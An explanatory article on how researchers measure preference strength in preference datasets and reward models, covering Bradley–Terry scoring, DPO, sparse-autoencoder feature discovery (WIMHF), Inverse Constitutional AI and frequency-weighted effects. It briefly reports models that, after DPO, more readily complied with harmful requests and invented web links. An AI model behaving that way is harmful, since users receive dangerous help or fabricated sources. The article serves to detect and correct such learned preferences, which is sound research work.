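# Measuring how strongly preferences are held in preference datasets and reward models

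## Preference data, reward models and the meanings of preference strength

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about which of two answers from a language model is better. Each entry, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred response. Developers use these datasets in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant with particular manners and limits. This is practical because a rater can pick the better of two answers without writing a good one or explaining what makes it good.

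A preference label does not record why a response was chosen. A model trained on a few hundred thousand pairs can learn to prefer bullet points, blunt answers, or refusing (or never refusing) certain requests, even if nobody intended it. Researchers have begun to measure how strong such preferences are, both in the data and in the models that learn from it, but they do not all mean the same thing by "strong".

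### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the HH-RLHF dataset, which is still widely used. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, which offered two responses at every turn. On the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so their raw choices mark the responses to avoid. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

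A reward model turns choices like these into scores. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the usual construction: take a language model that already follows instructions, remove the final layer, which produces a number for every item in the vocabulary, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. That number, r, is the score of a response to a given prompt. To fit the scores to the labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the chance that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

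P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to one half.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. Response A gives numbered steps, response B gives the same advice in a paragraph, and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.8. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that A would win roughly 77 of 100 such comparisons. The training penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labelled winner. Here the penalty is 0.26 if the labelled winner is A and 1.46 if it is B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty over all pairs, so if responses with numbered steps keep winning, their scores gradually rise.

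Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the gap between them nor the prediction. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects instead of reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which it can do well even when the sizes of the gaps between its scores carry little information.

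The Bradley–Terry model also idealises how people choose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that real preferences violate two of the model's assumptions: that only score differences matter, and that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C). Annotators' tiredness, ambiguous prompts and disagreements about values also affect the labels.

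Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model before DPO training. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. If β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response four times as likely as before and the other half as likely, the gap between their scores is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21. This implies only a 0.55 probability that the preferred response wins. Each DPO update raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The weight on a pair shrinks as the score gap grows in favour of the preferred response. In this example the weight is still 0.45,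 but it is close to zero for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the thousandth pair in favour of headings may change the model much less than the first.

With either method, everything that made one response win ends up in a single number. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) show how that number could be separated in theory. If the rewarded concepts are statistically independent, the log-probability that the ideally trained model gives a response equals the starting model's log-probability plus a separate term for each concept and a constant for the prompt. Some terms are for things the developers wanted, such as honesty, and others are for things that happened to go along with winning. Independence is a strong assumption, since long answers also tend to have headings, for example, but the decomposition gives a reasonable meaning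 to the phrase "a preference for a feature". A feature here is a describable property in which two responses can differ, such as "uses headings" or "refuses the request".

### What the labels can reveal

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps in making a preference dataset: someone draws a prompt, a language model usually generates the candidate responses, and an annotator supplies the label. The paper distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that varies within pairs, so the labels could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the annotators chose. If the two responses in every pair are both secular in outlook, or both traditional, the labels can't show whether annotators favour secular or traditional answers, however strongly they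 feel about it. Measurability depends only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can check it before paying for labels.

This problem is common in practice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model never produces the religious reply, collecting more labels won't reveal the difference. The paper reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, using responses chosen to span such value differences, which found wide disagreement within each country. It also tests 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled in the ordinary way had at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% had at least one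 that expressed "survival" values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Asking a single model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

How responses are generated can determine which preferences a dataset captures. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM, which has responses from 21 models, with Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected using their diversity prompt. Annotators for both datasets were given the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the response pairs in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all, while those in Community Alignment differ in topic and content. If a preference does not appear in one of these datasets, the reason may only be that the responses did not vary in that respect.

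An expressed preference also needs careful interpretation, because a feature can predict which response annotators choose without causing the choice. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability and eco-friendly options is associated with a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Three quarters of the annotators place themselves at the centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompt. A model can still learn the association and apply it to prompts where sustainability matters.

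### Four meanings of "strongly held"

In everyday speech, a strong preference is one that a person feels intensely when choosing, but preference labels do not record that intensity. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The choices show which fruit the person prefers in each pair, but not which preference is stronger. Ordinary reward-model training has to infer such differences from patterns across many comparisons. Even a well-calibrated prediction of 77% in favour of numbered steps is ambiguous, because it could describe a population in which everyone mildly prefers them or one in which about three quarters insist on them and the rest can't stand them.

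Strength can also mean how much a feature affects the choice when the two responses differ on it. The win-rate effect, Δ, measures this. For example, if responses with headings win 60% of their comparisons against responses without them, the win-rate effect of headings is +20 points (60% minus 40%). Movva and colleagues estimate such effects with response length held constant. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, they estimate an effect of −31 points for refusing the user's request and +19 for Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type).

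By that measure refusal is the stronger preference. But the pairs differ on refusal only 16% of the time and on formatting 45% of the time. Multiplying this share, the feature's prevalence p, by its win-rate effect Δ gives the frequency-weighted effect, p × Δ, which is the feature's average effect on the labels over the whole dataset. It is about −5 points for refusal and nearly +9 for formatting, so the order reverses. Both rankings are correct, and which one is more useful depends on the reader's question. Formatting matters more to somebody who wants to know what voters mostly reward across the dataset. Somebody who worries about the few prompts that ask for something dangerous should care more about refusal's 31-point effect, which a frequency-weighted list might rank too low for them to notice.

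Finally, a preference can be strong in the sense that it is hard to remove from a model that has acquired it. This can't be calculated from the labels alone, because it depends on the model and on later training. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a report from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a model that gave many more web links on sensitive subjects after DPO on a public dataset. Nearly all of the links were invented, and Goodfire's corrections to the data and the training only partly reduced this behaviour. This shows that the preference was hard to prevent, but a preference that is hard to prevent may or may not be hard to remove.

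Most existing measures estimate the win-rate effect or the frequency-weighted effect, largely because these are convenient to estimate. Both require only the pairs, the labels and a way to identify which response has the feature. This can be done by an annotator, a language model or a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network that converts a dense numerical representation of text into a few active, often interpretable, features.

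### What the number is for

Developers would like to find unwanted lessons before a model learns them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the company found one only afterwards. The word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1, and the company found the source only after a further jump with GPT-5.4. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. This percentage counts the datasets where the difference was positive and does not measure the size of the difference. The habit also spread to conversations that did not use the personality, and GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company understood the cause. The reward came from reinforcement learning,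 where a model is trained on its own outputs, but the audit compared answers with and without a feature, as researchers do with preference pairs.

Preference pairs can teach a model harmful behavior that is hard to spot. Dolci, the public dataset in Goodfire's experiments, has about 260,000 pairs, far too many to read. DPO on it made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction. Goodfire has a commercial interest in such findings, but a separate study of the open model Olmo 3, *Where do LLM values come from*, found a similar pattern. The model became safer during supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and then less safe during DPO.

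Once a developer knows something is wrong, a measure of strength helps them decide what to fix first. To counter the anti-refusal preference in the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was most pronounced. On a safety test where guessing gives 25%, a reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9% of cases. After the swap, it did so in 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* found a similar effect when training a smaller open model, OLMo 2 7B, with DPO. Removing the pairs its detector flagged reduced a harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%.

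The numbers also allow comparisons between datasets, which developers often mix. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena data and lower it on HH-RLHF. Going along with violent or illegal requests lowers the predicted win rate by 14 points on HH-RLHF, whereas on LMArena refusing lowers it. Pooling such data may cancel a preference out or have effects nobody planned. Preferences can also conflict within a single project. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Comparing datasets requires features that are defined the same way in each one. Movva and colleagues' method discovers features specific to each dataset, so for this comparison they wrote a common list and had a language model check 10,000 random pairs from each dataset against it.

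## Finding features and counting how often they differ

Before testing whether annotators favour a feature, a researcher has to identify it. Headings, length and refusal are easy to think of, but few people would have listed something like the eco-friendly asides in Community Alignment in advance. Movva and colleagues therefore built WIMHF (the initials of their paper's title), a method that gets the list of features from the data.

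### From two responses to 32 features

WIMHF first turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then subtracts response B's embedding from response A's, which gives a vector that represents how the two differ. People can't interpret this vector directly because no single number in it stands for a feature such as "has headings".

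A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector in a more readable form. Its encoder computes an activation, z, for each of M features. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original difference by adding up M fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation:

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Training makes this reconstruction as accurate as possible while forcing most activations to zero. The restriction matters because a direction that can be used on only a few pairs tends to represent something specific. Movva and colleagues use 32 features, of which an average of K = 4 are active (nonzero) per pair. They enforce this average across each batch, so in a batch of 100 pairs, they keep the 400 largest activations and set the rest to zero. A pair of very different responses might then use seven features, while a pair of near-copies might use only one. After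 training, a learned threshold keeps the average at about four.

They also changed the standard design so that activations can be negative. A positive value for "uses headings" means response A uses headings more, a negative value means response B does, and zero means the feature doesn't distinguish them. In an ordinary SAE, which doesn't allow negative values, a zero could mean either "no difference" or "more in B". Such SAEs ended up with redundant pairs of features, such as one for headings in A and another for headings in B.

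None of this uses the labels, so what the SAE finds are measurable preferences.

At this point a feature is only a direction and a column of numbers, so it still needs a description. A language model reads five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's activations and writes a short phrase for what separates the two responses, such as "mentions environmental sustainability". It does this five times with different examples. To choose among the five descriptions, a second language model reads 300 held-out pairs on which the feature is active. For each description, it marks a pair +1 if the phrase fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the SAE's activations, and the feature gets the description with the highest fidelity.

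WIMHF then drops every feature whose best description fails a significance test. With 32 features, some would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance, so the method uses a Bonferroni correction. This divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a description passes only if its p-value is below about 0.0016.

Passing this test shows that a feature's description is related to what the SAE detects, but the two may still disagree on many pairs. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the SAE features' average fidelity across seven datasets is 0.33. The correction accounts for the number of features but not for the five descriptions tried for each. Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations.

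About 20 of the 32 features passed on average. Only about 5 of 32 passed when the researchers replaced the SAE with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most.

### How good are the features?

The features that pass go into a regression that predicts the label and controls for response length. Movva and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well the features predict the labels. The AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the SAE features reach 0.672 and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data reaches 0.766.

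The paper reports that a short list of readable features achieves, on average, 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the figure varies widely between datasets. On LMArena it is 93%, so the list predicts votes nearly as well as a reward model. On HH-RLHF it is only 30%, so the list misses most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset, and a ranking of the dataset's "strongest" preferences includes only those the SAE found.

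Some of the missing information may be in the prompt, which the SAE never receives. Adding prompt information to the embeddings barely helped on average, but on HH-RLHF one way of combining prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Information about factual correctness is probably missing too. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers before starting, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right.

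Community Alignment allows a different kind of check because some of its annotators explained why they chose a response, and WIMHF never uses these explanations. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the features active on the same pairs, and 60.4% matched at least one feature. With random inactive features, 33.3% did. The gap is good evidence that the features are related to people's stated reasons, but the 33.3% baseline suggests that many features are broad enough to match an explanation by chance.

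Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 features. By their median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The features had already ranked among the ten strongest in their dataset and passed a further significance test, so these ratings provide little evidence about weaker features.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, an independent group, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), reused the design with language models as the judges. They collected choices from three models on about 27,700 pairs and trained one SAE on all of them. Of the 32 SAE features, 18 were interpretable, compared with 4 for PCA, although PCA predicted the choices slightly better. They also extracted features from a neural network trained to predict the choices. This raised the AUC from 0.61–0.67 to 0.81–0.84, but at most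 6 of the 32 features were interpretable. The features that best explain a judge's choices apparently can't be described in a short phrase, which limits any method that reports preferences as a readable list.

### Lists written by people or language models

The simplest alternative to an SAE is a fixed list of features. Someone writes the list, and a language model marks which response in each pair has more of each feature. Movva and colleagues compared datasets this way. A fixed list suits a developer who already knows what to worry about, but it can't reveal a preference that nobody thought of.

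A language model can help write a list of features. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, had GPT-4o compare each text with five others and propose features that set it apart. They removed near-duplicates and features found in fewer than 5% of texts, then picked the remaining features that most helped a second language model predict the original text. Preference models built on these features matched or exceeded models built on a list written by experts.

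Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the labels instead. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written set of principles, called a constitution. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) works backwards from the judgements to the principles:

1. A language model reads a pair and its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
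2. An algorithm groups similar principles, using their embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
5. The method drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, and by default also those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

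Suppose a principle is relevant to 200 of 1,000 pairs and gives the right answer on 130 of them. Its score is 130 right answers minus 70 wrong ones, which is 60, or 6% of all pairs. Multiplying the 20% prevalence by the 30-point win-rate effect (65% minus 35%) also gives 6%. ICAI therefore ranks principles by a frequency-weighted effect, but without WIMHF's adjustment for length.

The principles help predict the labels. Findeis and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of a human-annotated dataset, so that the usual preferences were wrong. A language-model judge agreed with 34% of the flipped labels on its own and with 61% when given a constitution extracted from 324 other pairs. But the researchers call a constitution a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data, so another set of principles might reproduce the labels equally well.

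Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF and ICAI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50. In a regression that included both sets, the counts were 34 and 21. ICAI missed LMArena voters' preferences for unsafe responses and for Markdown, as well as the sustainability effect in Community Alignment. Its principles were broader, such as answering directly and with specifics.

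This comparison comes from WIMHF's developers, and it doesn't score the two methods in quite the same way. ICAI's numbers come from a language model applying the written principle, whereas WIMHF's come from the SAE, whose activations may contain predictive information that the description leaves out. ICAI also did better on one of the five datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, in the combined regression. Both sets contributed something in that regression, so it seems better to use both methods than to treat either list as complete.

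Other recent work also favours adding some structure to a language model's suggestions. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has language models compare items in pairs and explain their choices, then combines the explanations statistically. This recovered features significantly better than asking a strong model for them directly. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for differences between text datasets. SAEs tended to find more specific features than language models did, and the language models cost two to eight times as much.

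### What prevalence counts

Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the two responses differ on a feature, not the share of responses that have the feature. If every response in a dataset uses headings, the prevalence of headings is zero because no pair differs on them.

Suppose a share q of all responses has a feature. If the two responses in a pair are no more alike than any two responses in the dataset, the prevalence is

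p = 2q(1 − q)

If the two responses in a pair were independent, a feature found in 10% of responses would have a prevalence of 18%, meaning that exactly one response would have it in 18% of pairs. A feature found in 90% of responses would have the same prevalence. Responses in real pairs are rarely independent. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt will often both have headings or both lack them, which lowers the prevalence. Pairing a model that always uses headings with one that never does raises it to 100%, although only half of the responses have headings. The share of responses is the right measure of what users will see in a model's answers, while the average effect on the labels depends on the share of pairs that differ.

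Prevalence also depends on how it is counted. In WIMHF's tables, it is the share of pairs on which the SAE feature is active, and a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. By this count, 16% of LMArena pairs differ on refusal. When Movva and colleagues had a language model look for explicit refusals, it found at least one in only 8.8% of pairs. At least 7% of all pairs therefore activate the "refuses user's request" feature without containing an explicit refusal. Some of these may be partial refusals or evasive answers, which a reader might or might not want to include. If the win-rate effect stayed at −31 points, replacing 16% with 8.8% would shrink the frequency-weighted effect from about −5 points to −2.7. The win-rate effect would probably change too, since the two counts cover different pairs.

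The limit on active features also fixes the average prevalence in an SAE's counts. If an average of 4 out of 32 features are active per pair, the average prevalence is 4/32, or 12.5%, whatever the data look like, and the 32 prevalences add up to 400%. The prevalences of the 31 features that WIMHF reports for Community Alignment add up to about 390%, which leaves roughly 10% for the one feature that failed the fidelity test. Doubling K to 8 would double the average prevalence to 25%, even with the same responses.

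Prevalences can still be compared between features in the same SAE. Formatting is active on 45% of LMArena pairs, far above the average, so it is one of the more common ways in which those responses differ. But SAE prevalences can't show that the responses in one dataset differ more than those in another, because a dataset of near-identical answers and a dataset of wildly different ones would both average 12.5% at these settings. A language model checking a fixed list can mark every feature as irrelevant to a pair, so its average isn't fixed in this way. Its counts do depend on the wording of the list and on how readily the model answers "neither".

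### Splitting and merging features

The data do not determine whether "uses lists" and "uses an outline" are one feature or two. In Community Alignment, for example, one SAE feature is "uses narrative prose, not lists", with a win-rate effect of −48 points and a prevalence of 16%. Another is unstructured prose without an outline or letter template, with an effect of −35 points and a prevalence of 10%. Their frequency-weighted effects are about −7.7 and −3.5. Counted separately, both are smaller in size than the +8.6 for giving direct, practical suggestions, which therefore ranks first.

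One could reasonably merge the two prose features into a single dislike of unstructured text. If they are never active on the same pair, the merged feature has a prevalence of 26% and a frequency-weighted effect of about −11, and it moves to first place. If the outline feature is active only where the list feature is, the merged prevalence stays at 16% and the order probably doesn't change. The annotators' choices are the same in every case. Merging can also hide a preference, because two features with opposite effects may cancel out.

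The number of features in the SAE has a similar influence. Movva and colleagues tried sizes from 16 to 128. The share of features that were both well described and distinct from one another fell from 39.3% with 32 features to 29.2% with 128, and the larger SAE did not predict the labels any better. Elsewhere the paper gives 18 of 32, or 56%, for what appears to be the same quantity at the default size, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages. A larger SAE can still find more distinct features in total. On Community Alignment, the count rose from 24 to 72.

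The researchers chose 32 features as a compromise between coverage and readability, which they describe as a judgement call. The number of features affects every frequency-weighted score. With four active features per pair, the average prevalence falls from 12.5% at 32 features to 3.1% at 128. A broad preference may then appear as several narrow ones, each with a low score, and a rule that drops rare features, such as ICAI's 10% cut-off, would remove many of them.

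### Would a second run find the same features?

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different features. Most evidence on this comes from SAEs with thousands of features, instead of 32, trained on the internal activations of language models.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared almost every time, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features were active less often and mattered less for reconstruction. Together, they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs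 were splitting that region into features in different ways. For preference data, this would mean that the overall pattern might stay the same in a rerun even if the counts for individual features changed.

The share of features that reappear across training runs depends heavily on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on a small language model. With 64 active features per input, 64% of features had a match in both of the other runs, compared with 56% at 128 active features and 3% at 256. They also cite an earlier experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs trained on a larger model shared 30% of their features.

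The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Under a strict matching rule, 2.2% of features matched those of the 500-million-token SAE at 5 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million, even though the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well. Two SAEs can therefore perform about equally well with different features, which is a reason not to take WIMHF's predictive accuracy as proof that its list of features is the right one.

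It isn't clear how far these results apply to preference data. An SAE with only 32 features has less room to divide the material in different ways, but it also trains on much less data. Movva and colleagues tested this by training two SAEs on HH-RLHF from different random starts and matching features with similar descriptions. They report that a feature in one run generally has a close counterpart in the other, and they found the same when they switched to another embedding model. But they give example matches instead of a rate, and similar descriptions are weaker evidence that two features are the same than similar directions would be. One match pairs "questions the user's intentions and motives instead of addressing the request" with not directly addressing the request and "instead asking questions or expressing confusion". The second description is broader, so the two features could easily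 have different prevalences.

To get a count that others can reproduce, it may be best to use the SAE only to discover features. A researcher could run it several times, keep the descriptions that recur, settle on a fixed wording for each, and have a language model label every pair using that list. This removes the quota on active features and the dependence on a single random start. The researcher still has to decide how broad each description should be.

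## From a feature's effect to a frequency-weighted score

Once a researcher knows which response in each pair has more of each feature, they can use the labels to measure how closely the choice follows those features. Movva and colleagues do this with logistic regression, the standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. They fit two versions for each feature, one to get a coefficient and the other to get the win-rate effect. A feature's frequency influences the coefficient much more.

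### The coefficient and the win-rate effect

To get the coefficient, they predict the chance that response A wins from the feature's activation z and from length:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses, and α allows for a general tendency to pick A. The researchers rescale z and ℓ to each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it is more common in longer answers.

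When z rises by one standard deviation, the odds that A wins (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are multiplied by e^β. In Community Alignment, the coefficient β for direct, practical suggestions is 0.39, and e^0.39 is about 1.48, so even odds become 1.48 to 1, a win probability of about 60%. The paper's text mistakenly gives e^β as the multiplier of the log-odds. The coefficient is added to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^β. Multiplying the log-odds would leave even odds unchanged, because their log-odds are zero.

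A change in win rate is easier to interpret. To estimate one, Movva and colleagues drop the pairs on which the feature is inactive and keep only the direction of the activation on the rest: 1 if A has more of the feature, 0 if B does. They fit the regression again. Then they compare the model's predicted win rate for A when A has the feature with its prediction when B has it, leaving the length difference unchanged. The average of this difference is the win-rate effect:

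Δ = average of [σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ)]

Statisticians call this an average marginal effect. Suppose α is −0.4 and β is 0.8. If the two responses are equally long, A's predicted win rate is 60% with the feature and 40% without it, a difference of 20 points. If A is enough longer that γℓ is 1.5, the predictions are 87% and 75%, a difference of 12 points. The coefficient is the same in both cases, but the feature adds less in the second because A's length already makes it likely to win. The win-rate effect therefore depends partly on how much the responses in a dataset differ in length.

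Because only the direction is kept, a weak activation counts as much as a strong one here, as it does for prevalence.

Published effects don't all use the same scale. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures which of two items language models choose. For each feature, it reports the estimated chance that an item with the feature beats an equivalent item without it, minus one half. A feature that wins 60% of the time scores 10 points on that scale and 20 points on WIMHF's, which subtracts the other side's 40% win rate. The paper also reports plain win rates, excluding ties, where the feature favours neither item. Neither of the paper's measures shows how often the feature makes a difference.

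### Multiplying by prevalence

Movva and colleagues list win-rate effects and prevalences side by side but don't multiply them. The case for multiplying them is simple arithmetic. Code each pair by which response has more of the feature:

- D = +1 if response A does, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does.
- Y = +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins.

The product D × Y is +1 when the winner has more of the feature, −1 when the loser does, and 0 when the responses don't differ. In other words, it is the chosen response's feature minus the rejected response's. If a share p of pairs differ, and the response with the feature wins a share w of those, the average over all pairs is

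p × w − p × (1 − w) = p × (2w − 1) = p × Δ

Inverse Constitutional AI scores a principle by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Dividing this score by the number of pairs gives the same average.

This average is closely related to the covariance of D and Y, which measures how far they vary together. If A has the feature as often as B does, D averages zero and the covariance is exactly p × Δ. Analysts usually code the label as 1 or 0 instead of +1 or −1, which halves the covariance, so p × Δ is twice the covariance with that label. But if a dataset always lists the preferred response first, Y never varies and the covariance is zero, even though the average of chosen minus rejected is still p × Δ. Movva and colleagues avoid this by randomly swapping the two responses.

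For a feature that is either present or absent, you can get the same number even more quickly by subtracting the share of rejected responses that have it from the share of chosen responses that have it. If 54% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected ones use headings, the frequency-weighted effect is 4 points. But these two shares alone can't separate effect from frequency. The two responses might differ in their use of headings in 20% of pairs, with a 20-point effect, or they might differ in only 4% of pairs, with the response that has headings chosen every time.

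In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) derive how the frequency-weighted effect relates to accuracy in predicting which response was chosen. They study datasets in which a larger model wrote every chosen response and a smaller model wrote every rejected one. Their rule guesses the label from one feature and tosses a coin when the responses don't differ on it. Its accuracy is one half plus half the gap between the two models' rates of using the feature. That gap is the frequency-weighted effect, p × Δ, so each point of it gives the rule half a point of accuracy above chance.

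For example, suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 50%. If the models write independently, the two responses differ in half of the pairs, and the chosen response has the headings in 80% of those. The win-rate effect is 60 points, the frequency-weighted effect is 30 points, and the rule is right 65% of the time. This can happen even if nobody likes headings, because the labels follow the size of the model.

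"Preference strength" would be a natural name for p × Δ, but the phrase already has other uses. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for the size of the difference in utility between two responses, and propose a correlation measure to test how well a reward model learns such differences. *Compare without Despair* (2024) uses it for the average of ratings that each favour one of two models, so −1 or 1 means all the ratings favoured the same model. Like p × Δ, this is an average of signed choices, but it applies to models rather than features.

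### Other ways of weighting frequency

Other common statistics combine the same two quantities differently. With the coding above and a balanced order, the variance of D is p, because D² is 1 on pairs that differ and 0 on the rest. The variance of Y is 1 if A and B win equally often. Three more measures follow from the covariance by arithmetic:

- The slope of a linear regression of Y on D is the covariance divided by the variance of D, or p × Δ / p = Δ. Frequency cancels out.
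- The standardized slope, which is the change in Y per standard deviation of D, is √p × Δ.
- The share of the variance in Y that the feature explains is p × Δ².

Standardizing makes a feature's coefficient depend on frequency again, because a rare feature has a small standard deviation. If responses differ on a feature in 16% of pairs, its standard deviation is 0.4, and going from "no difference" to "A has it" is a move of 2.5 standard deviations. If they differ in only 1% of pairs, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the same move is 10 standard deviations. The standardized coefficient is the feature's effect divided by that number of standard deviations, so the effect looks small when the feature is rare.

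The LMArena estimates show how much the choice of measure matters. The first two columns of numbers are from Movva and colleagues, and the others are calculated from them.

| Feature | Δ | p | p × Δ | √p × Δ | p × Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown formatting | +0.19 | 0.45 | +0.086 | +0.127 | 0.016 |
| Refusing the request | −0.31 | 0.16 | −0.050 | −0.124 | 0.015 |
| Avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions | −0.14 | 0.09 | −0.013 | −0.042 | 0.002 |

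Refusal has the larger effect and formatting has the larger total, but they are nearly tied in the last two columns. Those two columns always rank features in the same order because one is the square of the other. Always picking the response with more formatting would be right about 54.3% of the time, and always picking the response that refuses less would be right about 52.5% of the time.

These products are approximate. Movva and colleagues estimate Δ with length held constant, so multiplying it by p doesn't give the raw difference between chosen and rejected responses, which would include any effect of length. The paper also defines prevalence only as how often a feature occurs, and the products depend on interpreting this as the share of pairs on which the SAE feature is active.

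WIMHF's own coefficient β is also expressed per standard deviation, so it should grow with √p. Near even odds, a change of 1 in the log-odds changes the win probability by about a quarter. This implies that β should be about 2 × √p × Δ. Community Alignment provides a check, because the paper reports coefficients for several of its features:

| Feature | Δ | p | 2 × √p × Δ | Reported β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
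| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.36 | 0.24 | +0.35 | +0.39 |
| Narrative prose, not lists | −0.48 | 0.16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Sustainability and eco-friendly options | −0.34 | 0.13 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.25 |

The approximation is within 0.04 of each reported coefficient. Some difference is expected because real activations vary in strength and the reported coefficients are averages from a model that gives each annotator a separate coefficient. The approximation reverses the top two features because their coefficients are so close.

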